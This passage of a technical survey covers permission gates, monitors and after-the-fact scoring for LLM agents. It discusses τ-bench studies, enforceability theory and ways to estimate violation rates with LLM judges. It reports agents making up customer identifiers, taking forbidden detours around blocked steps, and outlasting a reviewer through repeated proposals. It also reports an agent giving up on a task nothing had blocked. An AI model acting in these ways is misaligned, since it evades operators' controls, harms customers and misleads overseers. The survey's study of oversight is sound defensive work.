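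Explaining why a call was blocked doesn't always help an agent finish its task. *MENTOR* (2026) describes agents that stalled under DynaGuard, a gate that uses a language model. The model receives the earlier calls that ran but not the ones it blocked, so an agent that repeats a blocked call gets the same explanation. MENTOR's gate instead names an exact call that it would allow, such as a missing earlier step or a corrected version of the blocked call. For the refund agent, that could be a request for approval with the order number and amount already filled in.

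*AgentVisor* (2026) describes a gate that returns the broken rule, the constraints on a new attempt, and the part of the user's goal that is still allowed. The agent then revises its call once, and the revised call runs without another check, so a second violation could get through.

*The Detour Is the Danger* (2026) gives an example of another forbidden route. An agent must scan a file before uploading it, but the scanning service is down. The agent could use a different scanner or switch to an upload tool that doesn't require a scan. The file arrives either way, so a test that checks only for the file would pass both. The obstacle here is an outage, but a refusal leaves the agent with the same choice.

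### What τ-bench counts as success

Most of the experiments use τ-bench or its revised version, τ²-bench. Each task in τ-bench has a hidden list of the database changes that a correct agent would make. A run succeeds if the final database matches the result of those changes and the agent has given the customer any information the task requires.

τ-bench partly tests compliance because it checks the final state of the database. For example, the airline's cancellation tool will cancel a ticket even if the written policy forbids it. An agent that cancels such a ticket fails the task because the database is now wrong, so a gate that stops the cancellation can raise the success rate. However, the final database doesn't show whether the agent skipped a confirmation or guessed a customer's identity.

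Some tasks require the agent to refuse the customer, so an agent can pass them by doing nothing. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) found that an agent that stops immediately scores 38% on τ-bench's airline tasks and 6% on its retail tasks. A gate that blocked every change would also give a weak airline agent a score of about 38%.

### Many interceptions, few safe successes

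Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier Tax*, provide the main evidence that blocking has a cost. They ran two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, on τ-bench's 50 airline and 115 retail tasks, three times each. They compared three designs:

- **Tool-Calling:** the model's calls run immediately.
- **Triad:** the same model also plans each step and then reviews its own proposed action before it runs.
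- **Triad-Safety:** this is Triad with the policy's rules added to the reviewer's instructions.

The agent could revise a rejected action, but if the reviewer rejected three proposals in one turn, the third ran anyway. The table shows the success rate, followed in brackets by the safe success rate, which is based on the researchers' own audit.

| Model and tasks | Tool-Calling | Triad | Triad-Safety |
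|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% (0.0%) | 25.3% (0.7%) | 23.3% (0.0%) |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% (0.0%) | 20.0% (0.0%) | 21.5% (0.6%) |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% (0.7%) | 26.0% (5.3%) | 25.3% (4.7%) |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% (2.6%) | 5.5% (4.4%) | 5.5% (2.9%) |

Review hardly changed the success rate, but the two designs with a reviewer used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens. Sah and colleagues call this overhead the verifier tax, although planning accounts for part of it. With GPT-OSS-20B on retail tasks, the reviewer intercepted 94.1% of non-compliant proposals, yet almost none of the successes were safe.

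The researchers mainly blame what they call integrity leaks, in which the agent uses an identifier that it made up or did not get from the database. In one retail run without a reviewer, a customer hesitated to share personal details and asked for another way to verify. The agent searched for "John Doe" with the postcode 12345, the tool gave it access to an account, and the run earned full marks. A reviewer would probably have allowed the search, because its instructions required it to approve every search for a customer's ID. The audit found integrity leaks in 93.7% of GPT-OSS-20B's retail runs.

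Sah and colleagues propose a gate, written in ordinary code, that accepts an identifier only if an earlier tool result contains it. The refund shop's gate would also have to accept identifiers from the customer's messages, or it would block the order number she typed.

The experiment is weak evidence that rejections cause failures. An agent that does nothing scores 38% on the airline tasks and 6% on the retail tasks. All six airline results and GLM-4-9B's retail results are below those scores, so these models mostly failed with or without a reviewer. In the two designs with a reviewer, 21.3% of runs without a rejection or a tool error succeeded, compared with 18.7% of runs with only a rejection. Some of that small gap may be because harder tasks led to more rejections. Of the runs with both a rejection and a tool error, only 7.7% succeeded.

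The safe success rates are also doubtful. The paper's detailed example of a safe recovery is a run of GPT-OSS-20B with Triad-Safety on an airline task. The reviewer stops a refund that the policy forbids, and the agent explains the rule and transfers the customer to a person. But the table lists no safe successes for that combination. Either the example comes from a different set of runs, or the audit counted some acceptable runs as violations.

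### Gates that raised the success rate

Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, found that blocking can help an agent succeed. They tested GPT-4o mini, an older and cheaper model, on τ²-bench's 50 airline tasks. In 78% of its failures, the final database was wrong although no tool had reported an error. The researchers added four gates in ordinary code, which checked:

1. whether a reservation was eligible for cancellation;
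2. whether a baggage change followed the allowance;
3. whether a change would alter the number of passengers, which the policy forbids;
4. whether the agent had read a record before changing it.

Each refusal came with a reason.

| Model and tasks | Success without gates | Success with gates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, all 50 tasks | 29.6% | 42.0% |
| The 26 tasks in which a gate refused something | 13.8% | 33.1% |
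| The other 24 tasks | 46.7% | 51.7% |
| GPT-5.2, all 50 tasks | 61.2% | 71.6% |
| The 18 tasks in which a gate refused something | 33.3% | 66.7% |
| The other 32 tasks | 76.9% | 74.4% |

Each figure comes from five runs per task. For GPT-4o mini, another 15 runs per task gave almost the same gain, from 30.8% to 43.1%. The gain was concentrated in tasks where a gate had blocked something, which is consistent with the gates causing it. Reddy and colleagues didn't repeat the GPT-5.2 test, and its 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from 0.4 to 20.8 points. Although GPT-5.2 is a much stronger model, it still attempted forbidden changes in 43 of 250 runs.

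In one task, a customer gives false information to get a cancellation that the policy doesn't allow. Agents with the gates solved this task in all 16 runs, while those without them solved it at most once in 16. The gate used the booking record, so the customer's story had no effect on its decision.

The correct result in this case was to leave the booking alone, so blocking the call was almost enough to pass. When a task required a different action, the agent did not always take it after a refusal. In another task, a gate repeatedly refused GPT-4o mini, which kept trying and failed all five runs. With GPT-5.2, success rates were lower with gates than without them on three tasks in which a gate had refused something.

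The researchers wrote and tested the gates on the same 50 tasks, so the gain on new tasks could be smaller. On eight tasks chosen because this type of failure was common in them, the gain was 30 points instead of 12. A vendor could make a gate look far more useful by demonstrating it on tasks like these.

### Guidance after a refusal

*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent a plan to return to when a gate refuses a call. A language model first translates the written policy into formal rules, which people check. For each task, the agent's model writes a plan with branches, such as "cancel if the customer booked within 24 hours, otherwise decline". Dafny, a program that checks mathematical proofs, tests whether every path through the plan obeys the rules. For example, it would reject a cancellation plan that never checks whether the customer has already taken one of the flights.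 After a rejection, the agent's model can try again, up to eight times.

During the run, Soteria's gate checks each call against the same rules. If the gate refuses a call, the agent can consult the remaining steps of the plan. If the planner never produced a fully verified plan, Soteria uses the best partly verified one and relies on the gate to check the rest.

He et al. tested four models on τ²-bench's airline and retail tasks and on 43 tasks from Toolathlon, a benchmark of long jobs that involve files and other software. They compared Soteria with an agent with no gate and with three existing systems: NeMo Guardrails, which uses a language model to judge each call, and AgentSpec and Agent Behavioral Contracts, which apply written rules. On average, Soteria's success rate was 1.7 times that of the best alternative.

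That ratio counts a run as a success only if the agent completed the task and broke none of the formal rules. If completion alone counts, the published results give a ratio of about 1.16. On Toolathlon, two models completed fewer tasks with Soteria than with no gate. Claude Opus 4.6's completion rate dropped from 30.2% to 18.6%, and Claude Haiku 4.5's from 16.3% to 9.3%.

The largest gain came more from planning than from recovery after refusals. On retail tasks, Opus 4.6 completed 53.5% with no gate and 90.4% with Soteria. Without Soteria, it often gave up even though nothing had blocked it. In one run, it made 11 calls to find the customer, the order and the replacement product, then transferred the customer to a person instead of making the exchange. With Soteria, the plan included the exchange, and the model completed it.

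He and colleagues also added Soteria's parts one at a time on the airline tasks, which gives a better estimate of the effect of blocking. Adding the gate to a setup with planning raised completion from 54% to 60% for GPT-5.4 mini and left it at 62% for Gemini 3 Flash. The six-point gain is only three tasks, so the safest conclusion is that the gate did not noticeably reduce completion. Agent-C did not reduce completion either.

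Soteria had no violations in any test, but this result covers only the 98 formal rules that its own gate enforces. He and colleagues corrected some of the rules and added missing ones while auditing the results. The rules also leave out anything that a record of tool calls can't show, such as whether the agent misled the customer.

Soteria's advantage over other gates is also uncertain. In five repeats of the GPT-5.4 mini airline test with only three planning retries, Soteria averaged 50.8% and AgentSpec 48.0%, with overlapping confidence intervals. In the main airline test with this model, Soteria cost about 12.5 cents per task, compared with 3.1 cents without a gate.

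*Think Before You Act* (2026) tests a decision gate called JevAct, which gives the agent feedback but does not force it to comply. Ordinary code checks the facts in the tool records, and a separate model answers yes-or-no questions about the conversation. If either check finds a problem, the agent gets an explanation and can revise. After two revisions of a database change, the next proposal runs unchecked. This keeps the agent from getting stuck, but an agent that persists can still break the rules.

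JevAct's clearest gains were on τ²-bench's telecom tasks, in which an agent helps a customer fix a phone. The share of tasks solved in all three runs rose for all eight models, and for Opus 4.6 it rose from 39.5% to 80.7%. On these tasks, JevAct also checks whether an agent is about to give up before it has tried the required steps, which may explain much of the gain. On airline tasks, where that check was switched off, four of six models improved on the same measure and two got worse. The telecom gain disappeared in a test with a different model playing the customer.

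### Four possible outcomes

The Toolathlon results for Opus 4.6 show why success alone is misleading. He and colleagues' percentages correspond to these numbers of tasks:

| Outcome | Example for the refund agent | No gate | Soteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed, rules kept | It gets approval and pays $260 | 5 | 8 |
| Completed, rule broken | It pays $260 without approval | 8 | 0 |
| Not completed, rules kept | It asks for approval but never pays | 19 | 35 |
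| Not completed, rule broken | It pays $900 to the wrong customer | 11 | 0 |
| Total | | 43 | 43 |

The agent without a gate completed 13 tasks to Soteria's 8, but it broke a rule in 8 of its 13. Soteria completed more tasks within the rules, though it left 35 unfinished. It had no runs that both failed and broke a rule, compared with 11 for the agent without a gate.

The importance of the eight rule-breaking completions depends on which rules were broken. One Toolathlon rule requires the agent to read a file again after writing it. A run that skips this step can still produce a perfect file, and an operator might prefer that to an unfinished task. The operator would probably not accept an unapproved refund just to get a task finished.

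The category can depend on who wrote the rules. In one airline task, GPT-5.4 mini upgraded a reservation to business class, which made it eligible for cancellation, and then cancelled it. He et al. count the upgrade as a workaround that the policy doesn't permit. τ²-bench gave the run full credit because the final database matched the expected one. The expected database probably included the upgrade, so the task's author may have considered it acceptable.

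### When blocking helps and when it hurts

Blocking helps most when the forbidden action would spoil the result and the agent couldn't undo it. If a tool already rejects forbidden actions, a separate gate that blocks them adds little. Reddy and colleagues tested this on eight retail tasks from τ²-bench, where the tools enforce many of the rules. With the gate, the number of successful runs fell from 40 of 64 to 37, mostly because a bug in the gate blocked corrected calls that the tool would have accepted.

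Accurate rules matter just as much. Reddy and colleagues compared each refusal with the task's reference solution. All 161 of the cancellation gate's refusals were correct, but only 2 of the baggage gate's 42 were, so it mostly blocked legitimate changes. Rules can also be correct but incomplete. *Think Before You Act* examined 101 incorrect database changes and found that 42 violated nothing that the gate's policy questions covered. For example, a refund can be within the limit and approved by the manager but for the wrong item.

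The value of feedback varies by model. In a single run of the airline tasks, GPT-4.1 succeeded 50% of the time without JevAct and 72% with it. Sending back every database change once without checking it left success at 50%, so GPT-4.1 needed feedback on what was wrong. For GPT-OSS-120B, sending back every change and using the full JevAct gate both raised the share of tasks solved in all three runs from 32% to 42%. Some of the gain from a gate may therefore come from giving the agent a second try.

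More attempts do little to help an agent that can't find a permitted way to complete its task. In Sah and colleagues' experiment, only 28 runs reached the limit of three rejected proposals in one turn, and one of them succeeded. In a separate test with GPT-OSS-20B on retail tasks, raising the limit on conversation turns from 15 to 30 increased the success rate from 3.2% to 5.2%, but limits of up to 80 turns didn't increase it further. A stronger agent might use the extra turns better.

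## Which rules can be enforced in advance and which can only be checked afterwards

A gate can refuse a $900 refund, but if the agent forgets the confirmation email, there is no call to refuse. A faster or more accurate gate would have the same problem, because it must decide before the rest of the run has happened. More than twenty years ago, computer scientists worked out which rules a gate cannot enforce because of this limit. They were studying ordinary programs, but their results concern sequences of actions, so they also apply when a language model chooses the actions.

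### Rules that a gate can enforce by stopping a run

Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), studied monitors that follow a program step by step and stop it when the next step would break a rule. He proved that such monitors can enforce only safety properties, which are rules that some bad thing never happens. A run that breaks a safety property does so at a definite point, and nothing that follows can make it acceptable again. More exactly:

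*A rule is a safety property if every run that breaks it has a finite beginning such that all runs with that beginning also break it.*

The proof rests on what the monitor lacks:

1. It has no information about other runs, so the rule must give a verdict on each run separately.
2. It has no information about how the run will continue, and the run could end at any step. If the steps so far would be unacceptable as a complete run, the monitor has to stop there, even if the program was about to put things right.
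3. It has to act after a finite number of steps, so every violation must show in some finite part of the run.

Rule 2, on identity checks, meets all three conditions. Once the agent has opened an order without a check, no later check can repair the run. Rule 3, on confirmation emails, fails the second condition. A run that ends just after a refund breaks the rule, but adding an email to the same run would satisfy it. A monitor that could only stop runs would therefore have to block every refund.

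Schneider describes these monitors as automata, which have a current state and a list of permitted moves. An automaton for rule 2 could start in a state called "unverified", where the agent may do anything except open an order. A successful check of a customer's identity would move it to "verified", where the agent may also open that customer's orders. Several automata running side by side enforce all their rules at once, so the shop could write and test a separate gate for each rule.

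Most gates for agents refuse a call and let the run continue, whereas Schneider's monitors end the run. Schneider also considered monitors that can do either and found that they cannot enforce any more rules than monitors that can only end the run.

Some safety properties are still unenforceable. Suppose the shop requires the email within ten minutes of the refund. This is a safety property because a breach happens at a definite moment, but stopping the agent cannot prevent the breach because time keeps passing. Basin et al. (2012) refine Schneider's account by separating actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe, such as the passing of time or a bank's decision to reject a transfer.

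A deadline counted in steps is enforceable. The shop could forbid every action between the refund and the email, and a gate could refuse any other action the agent proposed after the refund. But the agent could obey this rule by doing nothing after the refund, and the email would never be sent. Schneider gives almost the same example, in which a seller who has taken a payment may do nothing except deliver the service. The monitor can block any other action, but it can't make the seller deliver.

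### Gates that hold back or add actions

A gate with more powers can enforce more rules. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003), in *Edit Automata*, compared four kinds of monitor:

| Monitor | Powers | Possible use in the refund shop |
|---|---|---|
| Truncation automaton | Stop the run | End the run when the agent proposes an unapproved refund |
| Suppression automaton | Stop the run or drop single actions | Drop the unapproved refund and let the agent continue |
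| Insertion automaton | Stop the run or add actions | Send a standard confirmation email with each refund |
| Edit automaton | All of these | Hold the refund until the agent also proposes the email, then carry out both |

Ligatti and colleagues require a monitor to be sound, meaning that whatever it lets through obeys the rule, and transparent, meaning that it doesn't change the meaning of runs that already obeyed the rule. How much the extra powers help depends on how strictly one reads the transparency requirement.

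On the strict reading, each action in an acceptable run must go through before the monitor processes the next one. If the program can attempt actions in any order, even an edit automaton can enforce only safety properties. On the looser reading, the result only has to be equivalent to what the program would have done, so an edit automaton can enforce any rule that a computer can decide for a single finite run. It holds back every action until the actions so far form an acceptable run, then releases them together. If the run never becomes acceptable, the held actions never happen.

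Ligatti and colleagues illustrate this with a market where anyone who takes apples must pay for them. The monitor holds back the first action, taking or paying, and releases both when the second arrives. If a customer takes apples and then does something else, the customer gets a warning and the monitor cancels the deal.

An agent can seldom work this way, because it chooses each step from the result of the previous one. For example, it can't open the right order until the identity check has returned a customer. For this reason, Ligatti and colleagues say the strict reading is often right for interactive programs. The refund is one of the few actions in the espresso machine run that a gate could hold. The gate would return a message to the agent that the payment is queued, wait for the email, and then release both. The email couldn't include the payment reference, because the reference wouldn't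 exist yet.

Adding the email automatically avoids the wait, but the agent may send one as well. If the shop doesn't mind customers receiving two, an insertion automaton is enough. Otherwise it needs an edit automaton, which can add the email and later drop the agent's duplicate. A monitor can only add actions it can perform, so it could not add the manager's approval, because that decision is hers.

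A gate can also allow more actions when fixed code around the agent guarantees the required follow-up. Ligatti and colleagues describe programs that engineers have altered to close all open files whenever they exit. A monitor can let such a program open a file because the code is certain to close it. If the shop's harness always sends a confirmation before ending a run that contains a refund, the gate can allow the refund for the same reason.

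### Rules about more than one run

A monitor of a single run cannot check rule 4, that customers in like cases must be treated alike. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) studies rules of this kind. A hyperproperty classifies a whole system, represented by the set of all its possible runs, as acceptable or unacceptable, whereas an ordinary property classifies each run separately.

In one of their examples, "the mean response time in each run is under one second" is an ordinary property, because each run passes or fails on its own. "The mean response time over all runs is under one second" is a hyperproperty, because whether a run is acceptable depends on the others. A run with a ten-second delay may be fine if such runs are rare.

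A strict version of rule 4 would be:

*For any two runs with like cases, the outcomes are the same.*

Two runs are enough to violate this version of the rule, so a gate with a record of all earlier refunds could compare each new refund with them and refuse any that was inconsistent with a similar case. But it couldn't make the agent pay a customer whose claim the agent had wrongly rejected, and if the first decision in a series was wrong, the gate would refuse later refunds that were inconsistent with it. A statistical version, such as "approval rates for two groups of customers must be within two points of each other", can only be checked over many runs, and there may be no single run to blame for a breach.

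Clarkson and Schneider also show that restricting a system can break a hyperproperty. Their example is a program that may output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit, so the possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is. If a programmer removes the first two options, the program always reveals the secret, even though everything it now does was already possible before.

The refund shop could have a similar problem if its identity gate wrongly refuses customers with foreign postcodes more often than others. Refusing too many customers cannot breach rule 2, but it can make the shop treat similar customers differently. After adding a gate for one rule, a team should therefore measure equal treatment again.

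### Sorting the refund agent's rules

Rule 1 has a limit and an exception for approved refunds, and the two need different information. The table also includes quality because an operator might want to enforce that too.

| Rule | What decides it | When a violation becomes certain | What a gate can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The $200 limit | The amount in one call | When the agent proposes the refund | Enforce it |
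| 1. The exception for approved refunds | The call and a record of the approval | When the agent proposes the refund | Enforce it if it can read the record |
| 2. Identity before order | The call and the earlier steps | When the agent proposes to open the order | Enforce it if it keeps the run's history |
| 3. Confirmation email | What follows the refund | At a deadline or the end of the run | Hold the refund or send the email itself |
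| 4. Equal treatment | Other customers' runs | When someone compares the runs | Enforce a stricter substitute |
| Quality | Often the result of the run | After the run, sometimes weeks later | Check parts of it, such as the final reply |

Quality has the same difficulty as rule 3, because halfway through almost any run the customer has no money and no answer, yet the run may still end well. A gate can check some parts of quality. The final reply is an action, so a model could review its tone before the customer receives it. But whether the refund solved her problem depends on what happens later.

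### Rewriting a rule so that a gate can enforce it

An operator who can't enforce a rule can sometimes enforce a different one that gives the same protection. For rule 3, the shop could replace the agent's separate refund and email tools with one tool that does both. The agent then can't request a refund without an email. The new tool should save the payment order and the email together, so that neither is stored alone, and retry the email until the mail server accepts it. This guarantees that the shop sends the email, though the customer's address may still be wrong.

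For rule 4, the shop could replace "treat like cases alike" with a fixed refund table. For example, if a machine arrives broken and the customer complains within 30 days, the refund is the full price, and the gate refuses any other amount. The gate can then check the rule using only the call and the order record. But the agent still decides what counts as "broken", and it can describe two identical machines differently. The gate also checks only the refunds that the agent proposes, so it would miss a customer who should have received a refund and didn't.

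Schneider notes that a monitor can always enforce a stricter rule than the intended one, but it will then block some acceptable runs. Systems that try to stop secrets from leaking do this because the exact rule applies to sets of runs rather than single runs. In the extreme case, a gate that refuses every action satisfies every safety property. The fixed table has a milder form of this drawback, since staff can no longer make fair exceptions.

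### Time, missing context and permanent harm

A rule that is enforceable in theory may take too long to check. Ligatti and colleagues note that a monitor in a real-time system may not finish its calculation before the action is due. A delay of a few seconds is usually acceptable for a refund, but not for a self-driving car. One response is to warn early. In driving tests, ProbGuard, a monitor that Dantas and colleagues describe, gave warnings up to 15.84 seconds ahead with no false alarms. But a prediction doesn't guarantee that a rule will hold. In a study of household agents, the same method reduced unsafe behaviour by about 65%.

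The gate may also lack a fact that the rule depends on. Kamath and colleagues let their gate look up some facts in the shop's database, such as an order's original payment method, but others are harder to find. A customer may falsely claim that her machine arrived cracked, and the gate can't use the database to check this before the payment.

A gate must also recognise every route to a forbidden action. In Schneider's example, a rule against sending messages after reading a file works only if the monitor's definition of "send" covers every way to send one. The refund agent could break rule 2 by using a general search tool that also returns order details, and a gate that checks only the tool for opening orders would not block that search.

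Scoring a run afterwards allows more time and context, but it comes after the harm. In the formal theory, no later action can repair a broken safety property. Ligatti and colleagues give the example of a program that has used a forbidden file and can't "un-access" it. In business, the loss may be recoverable even though the rule stays broken. A shop may be able to reclaim a mistaken refund, but it can't undo the disclosure of a customer's home address to a stranger.

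### What a gate and a scorer are worth

Lampson (2009) describes security as a balance between the expected loss from breaches and the cost of preventing them. Most of that cost is the time people spend on passwords, warnings and workarounds. He adds that organisations usually know neither quantity and seldom try to estimate them. A simple model at least shows which estimates matter. For each action the agent proposes, the average net value of a gate is:

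*q(1 − m)L − (1 − q)fC − k*

The first term is the loss that the gate prevents, the second is the cost of false blocks, and the third is the cost of the check. For scoring after the fact, the value is:

*s(qdrL − j)*

Here the operator recovers part of the loss from the violations that the scorer detects, and pays for each action scored. The miss rate and false block rate in this example are the ones that Anthropic published for Claude Code's auto mode, and the other values are invented:

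| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| q | Share of proposed actions that are violations | 0.001 |
| L | Average loss from a completed violation | $5,000 |
| m | Gate's miss rate | 0.17 |
| f | Gate's false block rate | 0.004 |
| C | Cost of a false block | $2 |
| k | Cost of one check by the gate | $0.01 |
| s | Share of actions scored | 1 |
| d | Share of violations that the scorer detects | 0.9 |
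| r | Share of the loss that is recoverable after detection | 0.8 or 0 |
| j | Cost of scoring one action | $0.05 |

The gate prevents an average loss of 0.001 × 0.83 × $5,000 = $4.15 per action, or $4.13 after subtracting about 0.8 cents for false blocks and 1 cent for the check. Scoring is worth 0.001 × 0.9 × 0.8 × $5,000 − $0.05 = $3.55 per action if the operator can recover 80% of a detected loss, but it loses 5 cents per action if the operator can recover nothing.

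The gate's lead in the first case is fragile. Auto mode's true miss rate could plausibly be as high as 30%, which would reduce the gate's value to $3.48. At the original miss rate, scoring would beat the gate if each false block cost more than about $148, which might happen if a refusal drives away a regular customer. With the values in the table, scoring beats the gate only if more than about 93% of the loss is recoverable.

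The model's largest omission is the value of the information gained from scoring, which is the main reason teams score a sample. In the formula, the share scored, s, only scales the result, so the best choice is always to score every action or none. Suppose an agent without a gate takes 10,000 actions a day, ten of which are violations. Scoring every action costs $500 and finds about nine of the violations. If the team uses these to fix a prompt and halves the violation rate, it prevents losses of about $25,000 on every later day, even if it recovers nothing from the first ten. Teams can learn similar things from a gate's log, but only about violations the gate recognised.

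The model also counts a blocked violation as a loss avoided, although the agent may reach the same result by another forbidden route. It leaves out the staff time spent reviewing the scorer's false alarms. If the scorer flagged 1% of acceptable actions and each flag took $5 of staff time to review, the cost of scoring would double. Finally, it assumes that a violation's cost doesn't affect its chance of getting past the gate. An attacker who finds a gap in the gate will use it repeatedly and for the largest possible amounts, so the average loss from missed violations could be far above $5,000.

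### The cases for prevention and for accountability

Supporters of prevention point to harm that nobody can undo. Dantas and colleagues list a wrong medication recommendation, an unauthorised payment and a collision among the possible results of an agent's plan, and note that analysis after the run cannot prevent any of them. Kamath and colleagues object that monitoring after the fact gives no guarantee. They add that if one customer can talk an agent into a forbidden refund, many others can use the same trick before anyone reviews the runs.

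A guarantee that a rule will be enforced covers only the rule as written. When a language model translates English into a formal language, the result is often valid in form but wrong in meaning. A gate that enforces a wrong rule can pass a run that breaks the intended one, and the clean record would falsely reassure the operator. Dantas and colleagues rate the evidence for seven of their field's nine main claims as very uncertain.

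An older school of computer security puts accountability first. Lampson (2013), in *Retroactive Security*, calls access control a failure and proposes to deal with breaches after they happen. In his view, burglars stay out of houses because they fear prison, and the financial system is secure mainly because it can reverse almost any transaction. In *Computer Security in the Real World*, he describes burglars as weighing a punishment by their chance of receiving it. He would keep some access control but make it coarser, so that it is more reliable and less obstructive. He argued in 2009 that strict controls tend to stop work, and that people then weaken them and nobody complains until there is a crisis.

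Another argument for checking afterwards is cost. In *ACLs don't scale, accountability does*, Udell (2002) endorses the view that accountability is a matter of processing logs. (An ACL, or access control list, specifies who may use what.) A company can store records cheaply and put off the expensive work of interpreting them until something goes wrong. With a gate, it has to do that work for every action, including the vast majority that are harmless.

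Deterrence works poorly on agents. *Accountability and Identifiability* formally defines punishment in terms of a record of events and each party's gains and losses. It allows for automatic punishments and for parties who stay anonymous. A shop can punish a customer who cheats the agent, for example by closing her account, and it can hold a supplier to a contract. It can also prevent further losses by taking the refund tool away from the agent, but there is little reason to expect the threat of losing a tool to deter a language model as the threat of prison deters a burglar.

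The argument from undoing does carry over to actions that an operator can reverse. Lampson suggested in 2009 that people keep two computers, a strict one for anything important and a permissive one that they can reset when something goes wrong. An agent working on a disposable copy of a database is much like the second computer and can manage with few gates. The refund shop has both reversible and irreversible actions in one run. It could pay refunds under $200 freely and reclaim the few that prove wrong, as long as it knows who received them. It can't take back an order history shown to the wrong person, so it has to check the customer's identity before showing one.

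## Estimating how often agents break the rules

Operators who score thousands of runs usually want to know the violation rate, which is the share of runs that break a rule. When violations are rare, the share of runs that the scorer flags can be ten times higher than the true rate, even if the scorer is good. This happens because a small error rate on a huge number of compliant runs produces more flags than the violations do.

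### Rare violations and false flags

Suppose a large retailer runs a refund agent 100,000 times in a month. One rule requires the agent to get the customer's clear consent before it pays a refund to a gift card. Customers can agree in many ways, so the retailer uses an LLM judge to check for it. The agent breaks the rule in 200 runs, or 0.2%. The judge has a sensitivity of 90%, so it flags 90% of violations, and a specificity of 98%, so it passes 98% of compliant runs.

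| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Compliant runs | 1,996 | 97,804 | 99,800 |
| Total | 2,176 | 97,824 | 100,000 |

Only 180 of the 2,176 flags are real, a precision of 8.3%. The raw rate is 2.18%, about eleven times the true one.

Pinterest has the same problem when it measures how many views go to content that breaks its policies. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam et al., 2026) shows that the judge's false positive rate (the share of acceptable items it flags) matters far more than the violations it misses. If 0.1% of views go to violations, a false positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of all flags false, while missing 10% of violations lowers the estimate by at most a tenth. Pinterest therefore tunes its judge's prompts to reduce false positives first,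 as long as the judge still finds enough violations. When violations are common, the raw rate is too low instead of too high. With the retailer's judge, this change happens when about 17% of runs break the rule.

The retailer can remove most of its false flags without a better judge. Suppose only 5,000 of the runs paid a refund to a gift card. Code can pick out those runs and send only them to the judge. The judge still finds 180 violations but wrongly flags only 96 runs, so its precision rises to 65%. The same agent's violation rate is 4% of gift card refunds or 0.2% of all runs, so a report should state which runs its rate covers.

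### Correcting the flag rate

If the retailer knows its judge's error rates, it can work backwards from the flag rate. Flags come from violations that the judge catches and from compliant runs that it gets wrong:

*flag rate = sensitivity × violation rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − violation rate)*

Solving for the violation rate gives:

*violation rate = (flag rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)*

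Rogan and Gladen published this correction for medical screening tests in 1978. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) apply it to LLM judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. For the retailer, the correction gives (0.02176 + 0.98 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.00176 ÷ 0.88 = 0.2%, the true rate.

Corrections of this kind can be large. *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026) describes a model that labelled 2,977 British police incident logs. After the researchers adjusted for errors that human reviewers had found, the share of logs in the "uncertain" category fell from 17.3% to 5.7%. The confidence intervals for the rarer categories stayed wide.

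The correction is also fragile. The table shows what happens if the retailer assumes a specificity of 98% and is slightly wrong:

| Actual specificity | Runs flagged | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 97.9% | 2,276 | 0.31% |
| 98.0% | 2,176 | 0.20% |
| 98.1% | 2,076 | 0.09% |
| 98.3% | 1,877 | −0.14% |

An error of 0.1 percentage points halves the estimate or raises it by half. Assuming a sensitivity of 80% instead of 90% has much less effect, giving an estimate of 0.23%.

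To measure specificity to within a tenth of a percentage point, people would have to label about 75,000 compliant runs, which would take 25,000 hours at 20 minutes per run. A test on 100 correct runs, like Mohammadi's, is too small to give that precision.

A judge's error rates can also change with the agent it grades. The correction's denominator, known as Youden's index, magnifies every error in the numerator when it is small. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) measured the index for judges that graded two models' answers to exam questions. On biology, Mistral Large's index was 0.09 with one model's answers and 0.38 with the other's. Dividing by 0.09 multiplies an error by about eleven. A retailer that measured its judge on one agent should measure it again before using the correction on another agent or a new version of the same one.

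Pinterest usually leaves the correction off. Dobi and colleagues recommend turning it on when the false positive rate exceeds about a tenth of the measured rate, or when the judge's bias approaches the smallest change the team needs to detect. The retailer far exceeds the first threshold, since false positives account for 92% of its flags.

### What human labels add

Suppose reviewers label a random 2,000 of the retailer's runs. They can expect to find about four violations. If they simply divide by 2,000, they get an unbiased but rough estimate. Prediction-powered inference tries to improve on it by using the judge's verdicts on the other 98,000 runs and subtracting the judge's average error:

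*estimate = flag rate on the other runs − (judge's flags − human-labelled violations) ÷ labelled runs*

If the reviewers find 4 violations in their sample of 2,000 runs and the judge flags 44, the judge overstates the rate by 40 ÷ 2,000, or 2.0 points. Subtracting this from the judge's 2.18% flag rate on the other runs gives an estimate of 0.18%. The retailer doesn't need to know the judge's sensitivity or specificity. A later version of the method, PPI++, also gives the judge's verdicts less weight when they are less informative.

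Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that in large samples prediction-powered inference is more precise than the Rogan-Gladen correction. For the retailer's 2,000 labels, the published formulas give these approximate 95% margins of error around the true rate of 0.2%:

| Method | Margin of error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±0.20 |
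| Rogan-Gladen correction | ±0.71 |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±0.62 |
| PPI++ | ±0.19 |

The first two corrections do worse than ignoring the judge, and PPI++ does barely better, because it gives the judge's verdicts a weight of only 0.08. With about four violations in the sample, the margins are too rough to use as confidence limits, but they can still be used to compare the methods. So many of the judge's flags are false that they add little to the human labels. If the judge's specificity were 99.95%, matching the precision of PPI++ with human labels alone would take more than three times as many labeled runs.

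Lee and colleagues found a similar limit with real judges. They tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two chatbots gave the better answer. After correction, none would have given a more precise estimate than using the same human labels to score the answers directly. GPT-4.1 mini did give a more precise estimate on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

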